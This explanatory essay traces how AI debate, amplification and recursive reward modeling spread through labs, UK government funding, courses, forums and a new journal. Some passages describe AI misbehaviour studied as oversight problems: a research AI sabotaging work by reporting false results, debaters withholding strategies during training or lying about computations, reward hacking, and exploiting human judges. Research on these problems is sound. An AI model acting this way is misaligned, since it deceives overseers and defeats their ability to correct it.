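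Someone in the audience at Bowman's talk raised a more basic objection. People who want the truth rarely pay someone to defend a claim that person thinks is false. They use something closer to peer review, in which an author argues sincerely and a reviewer looks for faults. Bowman replied that a criminal trial is the better comparison because we can't assume a language model is sincere, though he thought debate could move closer to peer review. Elasky and colleagues later tested an arrangement much like what the questioner described, in which nobody had to defend a position they rejected.

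The group's most widely used product may be GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts in the right field can answer but other scientists mostly can't, even with half an hour or more and a search engine. David Rein and others wrote it to be a harder test for debate than short stories, because debaters who keep quoting a story will eventually show the judge all of it. AI companies soon adopted GPQA as a standard measure of their models' scientific knowledge, so many researchers have used it without needing to know anything about debate.

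### Irving's employers

Geoffrey Irving also kept working on debate as he changed employers. He was at OpenAI for the 2018 proposal and at Google DeepMind for the 2023 theory paper. He then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and studies how to make them safe. He co-wrote the 2025 work on prover–estimator debate there, as well as a plan for using debate to show that a system is safe.

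DeepMind continued to work on debate after Irving left, which suggests that the work did not depend entirely on him. None of the 2018 authors co-wrote DeepMind's large 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy. Its first author, Zachary Kenton, later led a 2026 paper on training by debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* credits that paper with the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

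### A safety case built on debate

The British plan is the most detailed account so far of how a developer might rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting, and some AI companies have promised to produce them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving imagined an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

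One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and they reset the datacentre. The developers train the system through debate, then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to its best possible play in the debate game.
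2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small once the system is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on limiting the damage from any one mistake. Let ρ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, and k the delay before further training corrects the behaviour. The setting counts as low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. With a perfect training objective, the total loss after T steps, relative to a fully aligned system, would then grow no faster than

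ρk√T

apart from a constant factor. The average loss per step shrinks as 1/√T, so over 10,000 steps this limit is a tenth of what it is over 100. A single mistake that destroys something irreplaceable would make ρ enormous, and the argument would give no useful protection.

The first claim is also hard to establish, because a system might avoid certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it would rather keep from people. Buhl and co-authors had some ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. They also needed a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and human judges who are right often enough. They left out questions involving value judgments and concluded that a strong safety argument of this kind wasn't yet possible.

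The sketch lists specific problems for researchers elsewhere to solve, which the 2018 paper did only in outline. A co-author of that paper wrote the sketch with his colleagues, so the British government's interest in debate isn't independent evidence that the proposal had persuaded new readers.

### Paying outsiders to work on alignment

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that started with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. This was a lot of money for the field. The news site Transformer estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

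*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* (2025), the fund's research agenda, explains that many of its questions concern scalable oversight and debate because the institute's teams and their collaborators had worked on these areas, not because the areas are more important. A complexity theorist looking for a grant would therefore have found debate problems already written out. The official call for applications, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, also invited people from fields that "may have never considered this topic before".

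The UK AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before choosing 60. By then the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The three projects the institute chose as examples go well beyond the 2018 proposals. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. The third project, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is the closest to debate because one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Academics can therefore enter alignment research through this fund without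 any reason to read the debate paper.

The fund's advisers include Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, and two theorists who did not work on it: Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, a co-inventor of interactive proofs, and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University. In statements published by the UK AI Security Institute, both theorists praised the search for provable guarantees, but neither mentioned debate. Much of their wording is almost identical, which suggests a shared draft. Although the statements are good evidence that respected theorists support the fund, they are weak evidence of what those theorists think of the 2018 proposal.

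In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August applications had closed, and the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

In June 2026 Irving and others from the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to alignment, to found a nonprofit called Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) reports $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution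 lands $160M commitment* (2026).

Not all of this money can be counted as funding for the 2018 proposals. In its launch announcement, Resolution listed amplification and debate under scalable oversight, one of five areas it might pursue. The founders also said that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train the largest models.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind did with the proposals

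Jan Leike brought his work on reward modeling to OpenAI when he moved there from DeepMind in early 2021. In July 2023 OpenAI put him and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a "superalignment" team, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far and four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan's interview with him about the plan, Leike gave debate, recursive reward modeling and amplification as typical examples of scalable oversight, so all three 2018 proposals had a place in the company's programme. He especially wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had done little work on alignment.

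OpenAI also offered grants to researchers who stayed in their existing jobs. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, who had helped fund the NYU experiments, announced $10 million for research on aligning superhuman systems. University laboratories could apply, and applicants didn't need experience in alignment.

The superalignment team tried something simpler than any of the 2018 schemes. Leike described two experiments on scalable oversight in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk he gave after leaving OpenAI. In the first, people planted bugs in programming answers from ChatGPT, and the team trained a model to point them out. The model became better at finding planted bugs. But Leike summed up the result as "a resounding 'maybe'", since people who used the model's criticism to judge real solutions improved their accuracy by so little that it could have been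 chance.

In the second experiment, an honest model solved school maths problems, a "sneaky" one wrote convincing wrong solutions, and both tried to persuade a small verifier. As training went on, people with 45 seconds to check a solution became faster and more accurate. Leike explained that this isn't debate, because the two models never answer each other and can't swap roles. He traced it to the prover–verifier games that researchers in Toronto had published in 2021, so in this case a company's safety team borrowed from a university paper.

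Google DeepMind stayed closer to debate but used a different term. Its 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, uses "amplified oversight" for methods that bring human supervision close to what it would be if the supervisor understood all the system's reasons for an answer, with debate as the main example. A literature search for "scalable oversight" could miss work that uses DeepMind's term instead.

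### In the classroom

Courses could spread the proposals to students who have no ties to the safety community. Daniel Brown, a professor at the University of Utah, has the agenda by Leike and colleagues in a folder of readings on a computer science department website. This suggests that a university class or reading group has used it, but it's unclear whether students had to read it or what they thought of it.

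Brown isn't a complete outsider either, since Open Philanthropy recommended a $140,000 grant for his research on checking how far an AI system shares human values, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research*.

The evidence is clearer for courses run by the safety community. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, produced an audio version of the amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues for students on its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. Such courses can lead students to use the papers in their own work, as Fleming's replication shows. But people who sign up for a safety course already think the subject matters, so an assigned reading in a general machine learning class would be much better evidence of mainstream acceptance.

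### Whether money makes the interest less real

New fields usually grow through grants and hiring. Universities expect their researchers to raise money, and few people can spend years on a problem that nobody will fund. Ohio State's *Event Recap* shows how routine this is. At a 2026 faculty event, the charity Schmidt Sciences offered grants for detecting deception in language models alongside grants for new kinds of computer hardware and for predicting how materials behave. Three Ohio State researchers already had $500,000 from the charity for AI safety. Charity funding wouldn't make anyone doubt a chemist's interest in materials, and it would be unfair to hold alignment researchers to a stricter standard.

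The work itself also gives some reason to think the interest is real. People who only wanted to please a funder would probably not have published two null results in a row. Li, Xun and Lijie Chen corrected the work of Irving's team, and the MIT theorists set out to do without debate altogether. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant for research on AI safety and complexity theory at Li and Xun's university, the University of Texas at Austin. The grant's title doesn't connect it to their debate papers, and the error they found was real even if the grant paid for those papers.

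Funding does affect the choice of subject, though. Theorists had hundreds of open problems to choose from in 2025, and the UK institute's money came with a list that featured debate heavily. The 800 applications show that many academics would work on alignment if paid to, but not how many would have done so anyway. Little unconnected work on debate appeared before large sums became available, which is better evidence of whether academic papers alone can attract academics.

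Hiring also makes engagement by outsiders look rarer than it was. Bowman was an established language-processing researcher at NYU before he joined Anthropic, and Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics for alignment research and later co-founded Resolution. OpenAI's superalignment team aimed to recruit people with similar backgrounds. A researcher persuaded by the 2018 papers in 2019 could easily have been working at a safety organisation by 2023, and anyone sorting papers by affiliation would attribute that person's later work to the safety community.

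## Whether to write for conferences or forums: what the researchers said

Safety researchers could post an idea on an internet forum instead of writing an academic paper. This was usually less work, and they could still get detailed criticism from colleagues. The researchers who proposed amplification, debate and reward modeling used both papers and forums, and some later explained what they thought each was good for.

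### Leike's case for papers

Jan Leike told the Future of Life Institute podcast in December 2019 that machine learning and long-term safety researchers had historically been "somewhat disjoined". He said machine learning researchers didn't think enough about how people would use what they built, and safety researchers wrote a lot of vague blog posts, which are hard to criticise or build on. He added that safety researchers who reasoned only from first principles risked reinventing existing work.

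He urged safety researchers to learn the language of machine learning, express their ideas in it and write papers that NeurIPS could publish. He still liked blog posts for getting an idea across. But he thought that machine learning researchers were much more likely to engage with a paper, and that a concrete technical claim lets readers point to the part that is wrong.

Leike also knew that writing for publication has drawbacks. As a doctoral student he had studied AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of general intelligence that nobody could run. He regretted getting lost in details that mattered for publishing papers but taught him less about real systems.

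The 2018 agenda follows most of this advice, since it uses machine learning terms throughout, but both it and the debate paper stayed preprints. Debate attracted far more follow-up work than amplification or recursive reward modeling. Style can't explain the difference, because all three papers were written in much the same style. A more likely reason is that the debate paper made an exact claim, that optimal play settles any problem in PSPACE, and described a game that people could try without any AI. That supports Leike's preference for precise claims more than his advice about vocabulary.

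He also hoped that safety benchmarks would draw people in. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had focused years of research on image recognition because anyone could download it and measure their progress. A good safety benchmark would likewise give researchers results they could publish, and perhaps help them get a job. None of the 2018 papers came with one. The GPQA science questions show the strength and the limits of the idea, since AI companies adopted them but didn't need any interest in debate to do so.

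### A forum in place of a journal

Another group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. The AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, between the amplification and reward modeling papers. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a main goal was to help newcomers start technical alignment research.

The developers of the AI Alignment Forum wrote in its FAQ that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they now thought a forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. Only 50 to 100 people could post there directly, mostly researchers at AI laboratories and safety institutes and their collaborators, and the developers expected that number to grow slowly. Everyone else could comment on the connected site LessWrong, and members could promote the best contributions.

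An author who wanted only safety researchers as readers didn't need a conference, because the AI Alignment Forum's members wanted to read work like the 2018 papers. In a survey of 34 people invited to the trial version, machine learning research of the kind done by OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they wanted to see it, and more theoretical alignment research scored 4.4. In the forum's first three years, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to a later guide to the forum.

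The forum thread about the debate paper by Irving and colleagues shows how useful forum readers could be. One commenter praised the paper's use of complexity theory, then raised several detailed problems. Suppose one debater, Alice, honestly states how confident she is in each of her arguments. She will sometimes be overconfident by chance, and her opponent, Bob, can study half of her arguments twice as closely and attack the one where she erred most. Debate would then disadvantage answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Short debates would also favour answers with short justifications. Someone defending a computer program could easily show that it is fast, but might not have room to show that it is well designed.

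A commenter also pointed out that Alice could run a long computation before the debate and lie about the result, because Bob wouldn't have time to repeat it. This is related to the obfuscated-arguments problem, although in that case neither debater can find the flaw.

Irving had no account on the site, so someone else posted his answers. He accepted that debate might favour answers with short justifications, but suggested that these might also be the answers people can be confident in. One of his co-authors was "not sold" on debate as a defence against a debater who exploits a weakness in the human judge. The co-author said the paper's wording on this was not far from their own view but was a compromise, which the paper did not disclose.

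### Confusion between laboratories

Wei Dai commented on Vika's November 2018 announcement of the reward modeling agenda, asking whether it was a subset of Christiano's. Dai asked because Christiano had already proposed in a blog post to apply reward modeling recursively, and Dai wondered whether the DeepMind team had missed it. If the two agendas were the same, Dai would be glad that Christiano's was getting more resources but disappointed that DeepMind had no independent approach.

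Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing recursive reward modeling, his team had thought of amplification as something quite different, a way of imitating an expert's reasoning. He said the clearest accounts of Christiano's approach were a post on iterated amplification and the new amplification paper, but he couldn't tell how they fitted into the wider agenda. Debate, recursive reward modeling and even DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo all seemed to count as amplification, and it wasn't obvious to him what didn't.

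Christiano answered that he used the term for any training procedure that alternates between two steps. One makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task among several copies of it, and the other trains a fast model to match the result. Recursive reward modeling fits this description, though he understood that DeepMind had developed it mostly independently. Debate doesn't strictly fit, but he and Irving expected both methods to work or neither to.

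Leike and Christiano had written the 2017 preferences paper together, and Leike's team had consulted Christiano about the agenda. If Leike still found it unclear how their approaches were related, an outsider had little chance of working it out from the papers. The exchange also shows that the papers were useful within the safety community, and they would have been even if no academic had read them. Leike could point to the amplification paper as a clear statement of Christiano's method, and his own paper compared the two approaches in several places.

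Christiano didn't think his influence depended on having many readers. He thought it quite likely that future training methods would take the form of amplification "even if people never read anything I write", and noted that AlphaGo Zero and Expert Iteration had appeared around the same time. He had meant the concept as a tool for analysis, not as a claim to own the area, and hoped he hadn't made it too much harder for others to get credit for similar ideas.

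Later work partly supports him. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) uses a similar training loop without citing the amplification paper, but it still needs known correct answers. The loop may well spread among researchers who haven't read the paper, though the part that makes it a safety proposal, training without known answers, may not.

The thread also cleared up a difficulty in the agenda itself. A commenter couldn't see why splitting a task into parts should resemble the "there is an x such that for every y" statements of complexity theory. If one agent divides the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 among others, where is the "for every"? Leike explained that this example described amplification. In recursive reward modeling, people split up only the evaluation:

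1. One agent proposes a plan, x.
2. A helper agent proposes the plan's largest weakness, y.
3. The user decides whether the plan is acceptable despite that weakness. If it is, φ(x, y) is true and the first agent wins.

The first agent therefore needs a plan that holds up against any weakness the helper raises, which can be written as ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). The commenter replied that this settled the matter. Leike noted that the arrangement resembles debate, except that the judgments needn't be yes or no and the human is more closely involved.

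By 2021 Christiano was clearer about whom he wanted to reach. In *AMA*, a question session on the same forum, he said his proudest work was either making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it, or the line of theory that led to amplification and then to an understanding of its limits. He wanted the Alignment Research Center, which he had just founded, to find algorithms that laboratories could adopt straight away. He planned to describe them publicly, and also to talk to laboratory staff and help implement them.

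He also said he heard about new research mostly by word of mouth. When asked how his work might turn out to be harmful, he suggested that people might feel they had to engage with his writing to be taken seriously. By then he seems to have considered people at the laboratories his most important readers, though this doesn't show what he hoped for in 2018.

### Krueger's challenge

In 2023 David Krueger, an academic who had co-written the reward modeling agenda, again argued for academic publication. On LessWrong he summarised several conversations with safety researchers outside universities, who told him they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers and had no time to learn. He replied that they were missing people with valuable expertise whom they had never met, just as machine learning researchers were starting to take AI risk seriously.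 Since nobody wanted to do the extra work, he suggested that funders make funding conditional on it.

Some readers with experience of mainstream machine learning agreed. One found research on LessWrong often harder to understand than academic papers. Another had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning, some of whom dismissed the work because they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics in it to judge the argument. This fits the Gates study, in which conference authors asked for empirical evidence.

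The most developed objection to Krueger's argument was that writing for conferences would take time from other work. One commenter divided researchers' work into figuring things out, explaining them to the safety community and explaining them to machine learning researchers. The commenter thought that for some projects, getting a paper into a conference would at least halve how much of the first two got done, especially if it changed what people chose to work on. The commenter also thought that academics who cared about AI risk, such as Krueger, would spread the best ideas anyway.

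The reward modeling agenda is a good example of that difficulty. It was already in academic form, but a main conference would probably have wanted new experiments, and recursive reward modeling was too undeveloped for a convincing one. Getting accepted might have required writing about something narrower. The debate and amplification papers already had experiments, so submitting them would have taken much less work. The history of debate also supports the prediction that a few academics would bring the ideas into academia, since Samuel Bowman's group at New York University did much of this for debate. But the group's first results with human judges didn't come until 2022, which is a long time to wait for ideas to spread.

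Other commenters defended forums as faster. One who had left neuroscience to publish on LessWrong thought waiting for peer review was an enormous slowdown, and preferred public comments to experts' private discussions. The response to the debate paper supports the case for forums, as does the obfuscated-arguments problem, which theorists took up from a forum post. But criticism also benefits from precise writing. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error in the first version of prover–estimator debate because that version had a precise definition and a theorem to check, the kind of writing Leike had asked for.

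Several people recommended arXiv as a compromise. Posting a preprint avoids conference reviewing, which even supporters of academic publication called atrocious, and gives other researchers something easy to cite. But it brings less feedback, and arXiv's moderators may reject a forum post simply converted to a PDF.

The 2018 papers followed this middle course, with mixed results. The preprints were enough for academics in Zagreb to discover all three proposals by early 2020 and for later surveys to cover them, but few outsiders tested them. Peer review might have helped, but we can't tell by comparing them with the 2017 preferences paper, because either its publication at NeurIPS or its much stronger experiments could explain its greater influence.

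One supporter of Krueger argued that researchers underestimate the value of publication because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an author spends four weeks turning a post into a paper and gets feedback worth one week of work. The author loses three weeks, but if the paper saves twenty readers a day and a half each, they gain six working weeks in total, so the field benefits overall. The opposing commenter replied that academic careers often reward the wrong kind of publication, such as splitting one result into several papers. Free preprints of the 2018 papers already provided much of the public benefit. A conference would mainly have added readers who weren't looking for the subject, and Leike wanted to reach those people.

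Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish academically create a "moat" around their work, since newcomers have to come and talk to them and more skilled competitors stay away. A commenter objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that dislike of tedious formatting explains the behaviour better. Krueger answered that he was describing an effect, not necessarily anyone's intention. Writing work up as an academic paper doesn't seem to remove such a barrier by itself. Anyone could download the 2018 papers, but most of the early follow-up work still came from people with connections to the authors or the safety community.

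About two years later, another comment on the post noted significant movement towards the post's position. A commenter who had defended the forum writers' motives also came to favour more academic publication. This commenter wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world later, but that there was no longer time to wait.

### A journal after all

In 2026 a group of safety researchers set out to start the Alignment Journal, the kind of institution that the forum's founders had chosen not to build. It planned to publish work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference. Scalable oversight was among its first topics. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, had co-compiled the 2020 catalogue of safety research. Irving was an adviser from the start, and Christiano had also become one by the summer.

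The editors of the Alignment Journal saw problems with every existing option. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers are rushed. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get deep expert review. The criticism of forums is at odds with the forum founders' hope of more comprehensive peer review, and the criticism of conferences casts doubt on Leike's advice to aim for NeurIPS.

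The editors propose to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one possible schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. Each accepted paper would also come with a reviewer's summary of its strengths and weaknesses, so that readers learn more than that it was accepted.

The Alignment Journal's summer 2026 announcement of staff and scope requires every submission to be available as a preprint, which wouldn't have been a problem for the 2018 papers. The journal wants theorems, protocols with analysed guarantees and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", so the debate paper looks like a natural fit. The amplification paper is harder to place, because the editors turn away training techniques justified mainly by performance. They also reject agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so whether they accepted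 the DeepMind paper would have depended on whether they thought recursive reward modeling was one.

The new Alignment Journal might not bring the two communities closer. It doesn't allow authors to publish the same work at a conference, so it could draw papers away from where mainstream researchers would see them. But its senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, and it plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. When a reader complained that the first announcement seemed to address LessWrong instead of academics, the editors said that they were trying to be a bridge, and that they hadn't been aiming at LessWrong but had written the way they tended to talk.

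AI may also weaken the objection that academic writing takes too much time. The Alignment Journal's editors intend to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, which should make it much quicker to turn a forum post into a paper. But a model can't supply an experiment or proof that nobody has done, and faster writing means more submissions for reviewers to read. The editors also suggest that if people increasingly write and read through language models, papers may come to look different and reviewers may have to do a different job.
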